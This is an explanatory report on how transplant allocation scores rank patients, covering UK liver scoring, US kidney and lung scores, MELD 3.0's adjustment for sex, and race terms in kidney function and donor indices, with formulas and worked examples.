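Moving to a need-based score would change less than it seems, because the TBS already measures mostly need. How the score treats age matters more. In Attia and colleagues' data, the typical older and younger patients have the same UKELD, so ranking by blood tests alone would rank them equally. But if older people die sooner at the same UKELD, as M1 predicts, leaving age out would underestimate their urgency and more of them would die waiting. The word "unadjusted" allows a compromise in which age counts for less than it does now. Narayanan and colleagues would rather keep age in the predictions, collect better data and limit how far the ages of recipients may depart from what society considers fair. They admit that dropping age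 would be easier to explain to the public.

An appeals process would help patients like Meredith only if they could see their score and how doctors arrived at it, so PSC Support calls the public calculator a prerequisite. The charity also wants centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system has proved fair. Doctors have used these livers to help some PSC patients whom the TBS ranks low.

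The review committee had finished by December 2025, according to *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025). Ian Rowe, a liver specialist, and Lisa Mumford, head of transplant statistics at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), took charge of implementing the recommendations. Rowe, a critic of the score he is now helping to replace, had worked on the 2022 revision and on both of Attia's studies. NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported in November 2025 that statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have.

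NHSBT does not appear to have introduced a new liver score by early December 2026. It did announce on 2 December that children would get higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). PSC Support has reason to worry about delay because, by its account, the draft review found that NHSBT had not implemented some earlier changes to the liver scheme more than five years after agreeing to them.

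## Predicted life-years in US kidney and lung allocation

The UK's liver score counts only the first five years of survival. In the 2000s, the committee that drafts the US kidney rules considered a score with no such limit, which would have ranked patients largely by the years of life a kidney would add. It dropped the idea after a long public debate. Since 2014, the kidney rules have used predicted survival only when allocating the best fifth of donated kidneys. The US lung rules have counted predicted survival since 2005, and since 2023 it has been one of eight terms in a published formula.

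The committee belongs to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation rules under the oversight of the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA).

### Life years from transplant

Dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years, and the US system mostly gave kidneys to whoever had been on the list longest. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), a consultation paper, describes how this wasted kidneys. Kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to people with few years to live, and the most common cause of transplant loss had become the patient dying while the kidney still worked. Younger patients who received short-lived kidneys needed another transplant later.

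The waiting list was also ageing. The share of kidneys going to people aged 18 to 34 fell from 30% in 1990 to 13% in 2009, while the share going to people aged 50 to 64 rose from 23% to 39%, according to American Medical News (2011).

Ranking by urgency would have worked badly for kidneys. Patients who could gain a lot from a transplant would have had to stay on dialysis until they were ill enough to qualify. Also, some patients on the kidney waiting list die of heart disease or diabetes, not from the lack of a kidney.

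The committee instead proposed to measure each patient's "life years from transplant" (LYFT):

LYFT = (years with a working transplant + 0.8 × years on dialysis after it fails) − 0.8 × years on dialysis without a transplant

The estimates use median survival, the time by which half of a group of similar patients have died. In the committee's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes would live 4.0 years on dialysis and 7.6 years after a transplant, a gain of 3.6 years before quality weighting. If the new kidney works for 6.0 of the 7.6 years, the weighted gain, LYFT, is 6.0 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 4.0, or about 4.1.

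The 0.8 weight for time on dialysis came from studies of how patients on the kidney list rated their quality of life. It works like the weight in a QALY, but it depends only on whether the patient is on dialysis, so someone with paraplegia would get the same weights as everyone else. This avoids the main objection that disability groups make to QALYs.

The committee also considered counting survival only up to a limit of 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years. Shorter limits favoured patients who do badly on dialysis, while longer ones favoured patients expected to live the longest. The committee decided against a limit because kidney recipients live a long time.

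LYFT was only part of the proposed score. The rest came from time on dialysis, and the balance depended on the kidney:

score = LYFT × 0.8 × (1 − D) + years on dialysis × (0.8 × D + 0.2) + antibody points

D rates the kidney from 0 (likely to last longest) to 1 (shortest). Patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' organs get up to four antibody points.

Suppose Ines has a LYFT of 10 and has been on dialysis for one year, while Walter has a LYFT of 4 and has been on dialysis for six. Neither has antibody points. For the best kidney (D = 0), Ines scores 8.2 and Walter 4.4. For a poor one (D = 0.8), Ines scores 2.4 and Walter 5.7. They tie at about D = 0.43, so Ines would rank ahead of Walter for kidneys with a lower D and behind him for those with a higher D.

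Dialysis time gets a fifth of the weight even for the best kidney, because the committee feared that patients with a high LYFT would otherwise get a kidney so quickly that they would stop looking for a living donor. This had happened with children, who received fewer transplants from living donors after they got priority for kidneys from young donors.

The committee's analysts simulated a year of allocation under the old rules and the new score:

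| | Old rules | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained from transplants | 48,187 | 51,589 |
| Years lived by recipients after transplant | 107,865 | 118,133 |
| Years with a working transplant | 72,814 | 73,772 |
| Share of kidneys for ages 18–34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Share for ages 50–64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Share for ages 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Share for people aged 50 or over with diabetes | 20% | 12% |
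| Share for Black patients | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| Share for white patients | 47.4% | 41.1% |

The gain was 3,402 life-years, or 7%. Recipients' total years after transplant rose three times as much, partly because the score favored people who would have lived longer even without a transplant.

### Ten years of argument

The 2008 score was already a compromise. A year earlier, the committee had presented a version that ranked patients for standard kidneys by LYFT alone. It produced more life-years than any other system tested, but far fewer older people would have received a kidney. Patients objected that their priority would never grow no matter how long they waited. Some people warned that patients with a low LYFT might lose hope and stop dialysis.

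LYFT remained in dispute even with dialysis time added. Responding for the American Society of Transplant Surgeons in *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues saw some advantages in the plan but wrote that LYFT raised many questions, the first being the lack of clear agreement on what role it should have.

The predictions were also uncertain. The transplant data covered people who received a kidney between 1997 and 2006, so they followed no one for more than about ten years. Yet the simulated recipients lived an average of 11.8 years under the old rules and 13.1 under the new ones, so many of the predicted years fell beyond the follow-up period. Like any measure of survival benefit, LYFT could also be wrong because of errors in either of two predictions, survival with a transplant and survival without one.

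Estimates of life years from transplant (LYFT) also go out of date as the candidate population changes. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* reports that people aged 55 or over grew from 33% of US kidney candidates in 1999 to 55% in 2021, and recalculates LYFT for this group with newer data.

The score was also hard to follow. LYFT used 17 facts about the patient and the donor, and the kidney rating used 13 about the donor. Patients could not have worked out their own place on the list, and that place would have changed with every kidney.

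The longest-lasting dispute was about age. The committee argued that LYFT measured health and that age was only one sign of it. But in the simulation, the share of kidneys going to people over 65 fell by almost a third, and the share going to older people with diabetes fell by 40%. Whether this is discrimination depends on what a fair system should equalise. LYFT counts only the years a patient would gain from a transplant, which are usually fewer for a 70-year-old with kidney failure than for a 30-year-old, even though both need a transplant equally.

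David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern algorithms, describes the kidney allocation reform in *Voices in the Code*. Robinson called the waste of long-lasting kidneys under the old rules "a moral and legal problem", according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Patients, surgeons, data scientists and public officials worked out the new system together between 2004 and 2014, according to HAI's summary of the book. Robinson presents the reform as a rare real example of methods that scholars mostly discuss in theory, such as public participation, forecasts of an algorithm's effects and audits.

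The forecasts mattered most in the dispute over LYFT. Before any rule changed, older patients could see how many kidneys their age group would lose. The designers of the UK's liver score, by contrast, kept the five-year limit despite a patient group's warning about it.

The US process was slow, however, taking six years from the 2008 proposal to the new rules. If the simulation was right and the yearly gain had stayed constant, adopting the 2008 score immediately would have added about 20,000 life-years over that period.

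### The kidney rule since 2014

By 2011 the committee had dropped LYFT for a simpler plan. The best kidneys would go to the 20% of patients with the longest predicted survival after a transplant, and the other kidneys would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The MDedge editorial *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* called the plan much better than LYFT but objected that it would still move transplants from older to younger patients.

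The 15-year rule was easier to attack than the 20% rule because it used age directly. The committee itself had rejected a pure age match in 2008, arguing that federal rules require medical criteria and that age does not account for illnesses such as diabetes. The final system kept the 20% rule and ranked everyone else mainly by waiting time. *Proposal to Change the Allocation of Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Nair, 2012) describes the controversy that remained when the public consultation opened in September 2012. The new algorithm took effect on 4 December 2014.

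It predicts survival with the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score, which uses four facts: age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier organ transplant. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US allocation scores, gives the full formula. It amounts to adding up one column of this table:

| | Without diabetes | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 1.262 |
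| Each year of age above 25 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Earlier organ transplant | 0.398 | 0.161 |
| Natural logarithm of (years on dialysis + 1), multiplied by | 0.315 | 0.216 |
| Not yet on dialysis | 0.130 | −0.218 |

The system converts the total into a percentile from 0 to 100, with lower percentiles meaning longer predicted survival. Patients at 20 or below get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest, though some other groups, such as children, have their own priority. The system identifies those kidneys with a separate index, which in 2014 included the donor's race.

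*Fixing a Mismatch*, which argues for matching kidneys by age, compares two patients. One is 27, has type 1 diabetes, has lost two transplants and has spent eight years on dialysis. The other is 64, has no diabetes and has not started dialysis. The first scores 1.262 + 2 × 0.032 + 0.161 + 0.216 × ln 9, and the second scores 39 × 0.047 + 0.130. Both scores come to 1.96, the 36th percentile, so neither patient gets priority for the best kidneys. For other kidneys, the older patient comes first if they have waited longer.

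Even if the two would live equally long after a transplant, their tied scores don't reflect how they would fare without one. In 2008 the committee rejected ranking by survival after transplant for this reason, citing the example of people with type 1 diabetes, who gain a lot from a transplant because they tend to do very well with one and poorly on dialysis. LYFT would have ranked many of them high, whereas EPTS counts their diabetes only against them.

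The committee had also rejected dividing patients into five bands, because in simulations this gained fewer life-years than the old rules. Another concern was that a patient could miss a better band by a fraction of a point. The 2014 rule has the same problem at its 20% cutoff, but it limits the effect of prediction errors. An error in EPTS can change a patient's priority only for the best fifth of kidneys, while an error under LYFT could have changed it for almost any kidney.

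Errors are likely because the score uses only four facts, which describe a patient very roughly. Two 50-year-olds with the same history of dialysis, diabetes and transplants get the same score even if one has severe heart disease. In tests by Matsuura and colleagues, deep neural networks did about as well as a linear model at predicting which kidney would last longer, so a more complex model might not help much.

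EPTS is designed to direct the best kidneys towards younger adults. The 64-year-old in the example has none of the other risk factors that the score counts and is still well outside the top 20%. Time on dialysis adds to a patient's waiting time but also raises the EPTS total. A 40-year-old without diabetes who has been on dialysis for a year has a total of 0.92. Six years later it is 1.64, and the patient may have lost priority for the best kidneys.

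### The lung scores of 2005 and 2023

Lung patients have no long-term equivalent of dialysis, so urgency has always counted for more. The Lung Allocation Score, introduced in 2005, combined the risk of dying within a year on the waiting list with the chance of surviving a year after a transplant. The first had twice the weight of the second, as MDedge's *Replacing the Lung Allocation Score* explains. Written out, the score before rescaling to 0–100 was

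days lived with a transplant − 2 × days lived without one

with both counted over one year. This is the survival benefit minus the days lived without a transplant, so the score counted benefit and urgency together. A patient expected to live 300 days with new lungs and 100 without them got 300 − 200 = 100. A healthier patient, expected to live 340 days with them and 300 without, got −260.

Both predictions come from Cox models. HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the example of a 51-year-old with emphysema whose predicted risk of death on the waiting list is about 3.1 times the baseline.

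The 2005 score ranked patients only within groups, such as everyone with the donor's blood type at hospitals within 250 nautical miles. A dying patient 251 nautical miles away was therefore placed below a much healthier one at 249. The score also did not account for blood type, height or antibodies, which can rule out most donors for some patients and leave them waiting longer.

In March 2023, the Composite Allocation Score abolished the groups. Each patient now gets points for eight attributes, up to a total of 100, and the highest total gets the first offer. The survival term now covers five years instead of one. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026:

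| Attribute | Maximum points, 2023 | Maximum points, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Joined the list before age 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

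Some of the weights came from a public exercise the network ran in 2020, in which people ranked the goals of lung allocation. Others came from "revealed preference" analysis, which works out the weights that would explain the choices people or rules already make. Valapour, a lung transplant researcher, reports that several rounds of this analysis led to 15% for the three biological attributes and 20% for patient access, which covers children and living donors. The final weight for patient access was 25%.

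### Two patients' totals

HRSA's guide calculates the score of a 69-year-old who once donated an organ, and of a 16-year-old who is hard to match. Points are rounded:

| Attribute | 69-year-old | Points | 16-year-old | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days lived without a transplant, out of 365 | 200 | 3.2 | 347 | 0.2 |
| Days lived with a transplant, out of 1,826 | 1,270 | 16.4 | 1,650 | 21.3 |
| Blood type | B | 2.1 | O | 4.7 |
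| Donors ruled out by antibodies | 51% | 0.4 | over 99.99% | 4.7 |
| Height | 195 cm | 0.9 | 91 cm | 4.7 |
| Joined before age 18 | no | 0 | yes | 18.9 |
| Living donor | yes | 4.7 | no | 0 |
| Distance, nautical miles | 260 | 12.9 | 120 | 13.1 |
| **Total** | | **40.7** | | **67.6** |

Survival with a transplant is simple to convert: 1,270/1,826 × 23.6 gives 16.4. Urgency follows a curve:

urgency points = 23.6 × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1)/24

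The curve gives the 69-year-old only 3.2 points for an expected 200 days. The same patient would get 9.2 points at 100 days and 21.5 at 10 days. The designers chose this shape to separate patients who cannot wait for another offer from everyone else.

The 16-year-old ranks first by 27 points despite being much less urgent. Being under 18 accounts for 18.9 points of that lead. A patient would need four more years of predicted survival, within the five years that count, to gain as many points.

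The maximum number of points for an attribute can be a poor guide to its influence. Survival with a transplant has one of the two largest weights, but it separates these two patients by only 4.9 points because both would live for most of the five years. Age group has a smaller weight but separates them by almost four times as many points.

### Results so far

Early studies found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths under the composite score, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* describes a conference study of 24,368 patients that found a 75% fall in waiting-list deaths.

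That figure probably overstates the new score's effect. The comparison goes back to 2015, before the distance rules changed in November 2017, and lung care and the supply of donors changed over the same years. A fall in deaths does not show that the survival term predicts accurately, since ending the distance groups could have caused the entire fall. HRSA warns patients not to treat the results of its lung score calculator as a reliable estimate of their life expectancy.

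There is less evidence on particular groups, and the clearest finding concerns geography. In comments to the OPTN, several doctors cite a 2026 study in *CHEST* by Valapour and colleagues. They say West Coast hospitals and some rural ones had far fewer suitable donors for hard-to-match patients, so those patients have to be sicker than patients elsewhere to get lungs. The score gives hard-to-match patients extra points, but these cannot make up for a lack of nearby donors.

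### A fight over five points

In October 2025, HRSA reported that lung offers had skipped patients on the list more often since the new allocation score began in 2023. Lungs were travelling further, and the patients near the top of each list were spread across more hospitals. HRSA told the transplant network to act, and on 20 November the network's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the score's weight on distance from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. The other weights shrank in proportion.

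The lung committee had advised against haste. According to OPTN (2025), its members were unanimously uncomfortable with a change, partly because skipped offers had already fallen almost to their earlier level. They voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that a 15% weight and a new distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on a change. In their hurried modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose at weights above 15%. Most of the harm to children and to patients with blood type O disappeared at 15%, but short patients remained at risk.

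Five points can decide who gets the lungs. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and distance from the donor. One can expect to live 100 days without a transplant and is 700 nautical miles away. The other can expect to live 200 days and is 50 nautical miles away. On the new distance scale, the sicker patient scores 2.0 points higher under the old weights, but the nearer patient scores 0.5 points higher under the new ones.

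The change took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment until 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, tried to gather more than 500 submissions against it. Many opponents objected that the board had acted before consulting anyone. Some also said the modelling had predicted more deaths among high-risk patients. The committee's record shows a less stark prediction, but everyone involved considered the modelling behind it rushed. The board does not appear to have made the change permanent. Unless it does, the new weights will expire after twelve months.

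A dispute like this is possible because the composite score gives each priority a numerical weight. A US lung patient can see that distance is worth 15 points and survival 23.6, and can demand that the board change those weights. Under the UK's liver score, younger patients were disadvantaged by a limit inside a statistical model, not by a weight that anyone had set.

The weights still leave out some value judgements. One is the lung score's disregard for life after the fifth year, which the liver score shares. Another is the number 25 in the urgency formula. A smaller number would flatten the curve and raise moderately ill patients' scores relative to those of the sickest, even if urgency kept its 23.6 points.

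### Plans for kidneys and livers

The network intended to write composite scores for the other organs too. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* describes how the public was invited to compare attributes in pairs, so that analysts could turn the answers into weights for the liver score. For kidneys, many respondents to a 2023 consultation wanted the new score to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused (OPTN, 2023). The kidney committee put out another paper for comment in winter 2025.

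By August 2025, work on new composite policies had stopped. HRSA (2025) acknowledged concern about the pause in a memo that linked the future of these scores to the problem of skipped patients. The board discussed restarting the work when it voted on lungs that November. In January 2026, the network's executive committee approved a project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation" for development only (OPTN, 2026).

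As of early December 2026, neither organ appears to have a composite score in force or a date for introducing one. Predicted survival after a transplant therefore still affects adult kidney patients mainly through the 20% rule of 2014.

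## Creatinine, sex and race in US liver and kidney scores

The composite score for livers is on hold, so US hospitals still offer most livers in order of urgency, as measured by MELD. MELD relies heavily on creatinine, which also makes the SOFA score misleading for patients with chronic kidney disease. In liver allocation, creatinine made women look less ill than they were. Kidney doctors combined creatinine with the patient's race in a way that made many Black patients look less ill. The US transplant network responded by adding a term for sex to MELD and banning the race term used for kidney patients. It later removed race from the index that rates donated kidneys.

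### Why MELD underrated women's urgency

The network adopted MELD in 2002. The formula adds up weighted logarithms of creatinine, bilirubin and INR, with a weight of 9.57 for creatinine. Any of the three values below 1 counts as 1, and a creatinine above 4.0 mg/dL counts as 4.0. In 2016 the network added blood sodium (Na), counted between 125 and 137 mmol/L, because low sodium also predicts death:

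MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − Na) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − Na)

Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle than men on average, so a woman tends to have lower creatinine and get fewer points than a man whose kidneys work equally badly. Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, found this pattern among 6,071 people who joined Spain's liver list between 2016 and 2021. The women's creatinine averaged 0.84 mg/dL and the men's 0.96, but the women's kidneys worked slightly worse according to an estimate designed for liver patients. The paper cites US research in which women received up to 4.9 fewer points than men with identical kidney function.

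*Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that, in large studies, women had 30% higher odds than men of dying on the waiting list. MELD, a score meant to replace subjective judgements with blood tests, widened the gap in transplant rates. Women's rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below it afterwards.

The transplant surgeon Julie Heimbach, quoted by Healio (2022), considered creatinine the main factor but named two others. Patients with liver cancer, who are more often men, received too many extra points, and shorter patients were less likely to get a transplant, probably because many donor livers are too big for them.

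Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, attribute more of the difference in transplant rates between women and men to height. In their US data, adjusting for height removed the whole difference. But women are on average shorter than men and have less muscle, so adjusting for height probably also removes some of the effect of creatinine. Among candidates at least 166 cm tall, women still had 8% lower odds of a transplant than men.

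Where women get fewer transplants, they do not always die more often than men. In Germany, MELD also reduced women's chance of a transplant, but *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found that 23.9% of women and 24.3% of men had died or become too ill for a transplant within two years of joining the list. Women died at a slightly lower rate while waiting, but their lower chance of getting a liver largely offset this advantage.

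### MELD 3.0 and one woman's score

Kim and colleagues published a revised formula in 2021, and the network introduced it on 13 July 2023. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives it in full:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 0.82 (137 − Na) − 0.24 (137 − Na) ln(bilirubin) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine)

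MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points. It also adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and lower levels usually mean more points. The highest creatinine value counted drops from 4.0 to 3.0 mg/dL.

Suppose a man and a woman have equally bad livers and kidneys. Both have a bilirubin of 5.0, an INR of 1.5, a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.8. Her creatinine is 1.2 and his is 1.5 because she has less muscle.

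| | Creatinine | MELD | MELD-Na | MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.5 | 20.9 | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| Woman | 1.2 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| Difference | | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Her MELD 3.0 score is the sum of 7.3 points for bilirubin, 3.7 for INR, 2.0 for creatinine, 2.2 for sodium, 1.1 for albumin, 1.3 for sex and a constant of 6. The total is 23.6, which the network rounds to 24, the same as the man's MELD 3.0 score. Under MELD-Na, she had 22 and he had 24, so she ranked behind him.

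The extra points for sex offset a larger gap than the table shows, because MELD 3.0 gives more weight to creatinine. Without them, she would be 2.2 points behind, further than under MELD-Na.

The flat bonus of 1.33 points cannot fit every woman. If her creatinine were 0.7 and his 0.9, both would count as 1, so she would lose nothing through creatinine and still get the bonus. The same would happen at 3.2 and 4.0, which both count as 3.0. Between these extremes the bonus can be too small, as in the example. Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues make this criticism and note that women lose 0.5 to 4.9 points through creatinine, depending on how well their kidneys work. But Kim and colleagues estimated the bonus from deaths on the waiting list, so it may also cover risks to women that are unrelated to creatinine.

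### Transplants and deaths since the change

MELD 3.0 performed slightly better than MELD-Na, with a concordance index of 0.869 compared with 0.862, according to *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*. A simulation predicted that using MELD 3.0 would reduce deaths on the waiting list from 7,850 to 7,788.

Several groups have since compared outcomes before and after the change:

| Source and measure | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
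|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasencia: transplants per 100 years of waiting | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Plasencia: deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 years of waiting | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| UPMC: transplant within 90 days | 46.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| UPMC: alive after 90 days | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Hep: died or became too sick within 90 days | 14.4% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
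| Di Napoli and colleagues: alive after 180 days | 92.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% |

The first two rows come from the network's official review, Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025). New technology had made more livers usable, according to the magazine Hep, so comparing women with men is more informative than looking only at the rise in women's transplants. In Plasencia's figures, women went from well behind men to level with them. In the hospital group's figures, from UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025), women closed a little under half of the gap.

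Deaths are harder to interpret. Plasencia reports slightly higher death rates for both sexes, though the increases were within the range of chance. Faster transplants shorten the total time patients spend waiting, so the death rate per year of waiting can rise even as fewer people die. The number of women who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 712 to 667, although more women were on the list. The share of women on the list during the year who had either outcome fell from 8.8% to 7.7%, and the share of men fell from 7.4% to 6.9%.

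Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the survival gap between women and men. Women still die more often, but in the paper's figures the gap shrank from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points between the two study periods, because survival fell more among men than among women. The reported 16% higher risk for women is an average over both periods, so it cannot show whether the gap changed. The paper also describes the periods as 443 days each, but by the dates it gives, they lasted about 323 and 416 days.

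A more serious doubt is whether the gains will last. Tanaka and colleagues followed 60,159 candidates until September 2024. When MELD 3.0 began, women's odds of a transplant rose by 36% relative to men's. The improvement was 18% when measured from three months after the change, and by the end of the study the estimated improvement had dropped below zero. The new formula may have moved many women up the list at once, with the effect fading after they received their livers. If so, results from the first year overstate the long-term benefit.

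Short patients also still receive transplants at a lower rate than tall patients. In Plasencia's figures, people up to 150 cm tall received 88.5 transplants per 100 years of waiting under MELD 3.0, compared with 117.6 for people 176 cm or taller. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that giving the shortest 8% of candidates one or two extra points would reduce deaths. Kim and colleagues had tested height as a factor for MELD 3.0 but found that sex had a larger and more consistent effect.

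### GEMA-Na

To measure kidney function more accurately, the Gender-Equity Model for Liver Allocation (GEMA-Na) replaces creatinine with the Royal Free formula, which estimates kidney function in people with liver disease and takes their sex into account. The correction in points therefore varies with how well the kidneys work, instead of every woman getting the same bonus. A team led from Spain by Rodríguez-Perálvarez trained the score on UK patients and tested it in Australia. Rodríguez-Perálvarez and colleagues later compared it with MELD 3.0 in Spain.

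Spanish women had a 57% higher risk than comparable men of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant within 90 days, with a margin of error from 9% to 128%. Women's risk was 48% higher than that of men with the same MELD-Na score, 27% higher with the same MELD 3.0 score, and 31% higher with the same GEMA-Na score. The last two differences were not statistically significant, but only 286 patients in the study died or became too sick, so it could easily miss a remaining bias of this size. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding from the lack of significance that MELD 3.0 and GEMA-Na corrected the disparity.

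The evidence that GEMA-Na predicts better is stronger. Among patients without tumours, its concordance index was 0.753, compared with 0.726 for MELD 3.0. In a simulation that allocated livers by each score, about 15% went to different patients. Of the patients prioritised only under GEMA-Na, 6.3% had actually died or become too sick for a transplant within 90 days, compared with 2.2% of those prioritised only under MELD 3.0. The MELD 3.0 group included more women, but they were at lower risk, as one would expect from a bonus given regardless of kidney function.

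Unlike MELD, GEMA-Na uses the Royal Free formula, which depends on whether a patient has a lot of fluid in the abdomen. This is partly a matter of judgement, and a doctor who wants a liver for a patient has a reason to judge generously. The researchers suggest requiring a scan or a recent procedure to drain the fluid as evidence.

### The race multiplier in kidney function

Until July 2022, race could affect when a patient joined the queue for a kidney, even though the rules for ranking patients did not mention it. Patients not yet on dialysis start to collect waiting time when their glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood their kidneys filter, falls to 20 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Doctors usually estimate GFR from creatinine, age and sex.

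In 1999, researchers modified one of these formulas to give Black patients a higher result. They relied on studies with small numbers of Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). A widely used formula from 2009 kept such an adjustment and multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, it was

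GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

Its replacement, published in 2021, has no race term and slightly different numbers:

GFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6:

| Formula | His estimated GFR | Creatinine at which he reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, if he is Black | 21.5 | 3.8 |
| 2009, if he is not | 18.6 | 3.4 |
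| 2021 | 19.7 | 3.6 |

Under the old formula, a white man with this blood test result was already collecting waiting time, while a Black man with the same result would have had to wait another year and a half to start if his estimated kidney function fell by one point a year. The new formula gives both men the same estimate, which is lower than the Black man's old one and higher than the white man's.

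The network barred race-based formulas for new registrations from 27 July 2022. The ban did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started too late. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to require hospitals to review their records and correct these patients' start dates, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

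In a proposed class action, patients accuse UNOS, which ran the network under a federal contract, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that UNOS has asked to be dismissed from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the results. The multiplier was part of a laboratory formula, but the network's rule used the formula's output to place patients in the queue, so checking the rule for bias would have required checking its inputs too.

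### How much waiting time patients got back

Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates regained waiting time, according to HealthDay (2026), which reports a study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They regained 51,061 years in total. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the average was 2.4 because some people gained far more than the median. At one hospital, the gains ranged from a month to 21 years.

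A gain of 1.7 years is large for a patient who would otherwise wait three to five years. By the end of the study, 7,484 of these patients had received a kidney. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began and then slowly declined.

The researchers found no significant change for other candidates, and a commentary published with the study took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. Some of them probably still waited longer than they would have without the policy, because moving one patient up a list moves others down. With a fixed supply of kidneys, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, who made up 31% of the total, would mean about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. The supply was growing, so other patients' rates did not have to fall. Any such harm may well be justified, because the policy returned places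 in the queue to people who should have had them all along.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any waiting time back. Some had never lost any, for example because they found out about their kidney disease only when they needed dialysis. Others had lost time but could not prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 had time restored and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

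The share of patients who benefited also varied between hospitals. Jesse Schold, who studied the policy's first year, said that some hospitals may have been better at finding old tests, and that patients with better access to care probably had more tests to find (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). The policy therefore probably did least for Black patients who had rarely seen a doctor.

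### Kidneys from Black donors

Race also affected how the network rated the kidneys themselves. The Kidney Donor Risk Index uses facts such as the donor's age, size and illnesses to predict how soon a donated kidney will fail. It adds up a term for each, and the total is the logarithm of the relative risk. Until 2024, the index added 0.179 if the donor was Black, which raised the predicted rate of failure by 20%.

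Each year of a donor's age between 18 and 50 added 0.0128, so a kidney from a 30-year-old Black donor got the same rating as one from an otherwise identical white donor aged 44. The race term was larger than those for diabetes (0.130) and high blood pressure (0.126). It kept some kidneys out of the best fifth, which go first to the patients with the longest predicted survival, and pushed others towards the bottom of the scale, where hospitals often turn kidneys down. Some usable kidneys may have gone unused as a result.

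The term had a basis in data, since kidneys from Black donors had failed sooner on average. A likely reason is a gene called APOL1. About 13% of Black Americans carry two copies of its high-risk variants, which make kidney disease more likely, and kidneys from these donors tend to fail earlier. If this explained the whole 20% difference, kidneys from the 13% would fail at about 2.5 times the normal rate and kidneys from the other 87% at the normal rate (0.13 × 2.5 + 0.87 × 1 ≈ 1.2). The index would then have made kidneys from the 87% look worse than they were and kidneys from the 13% look much better.

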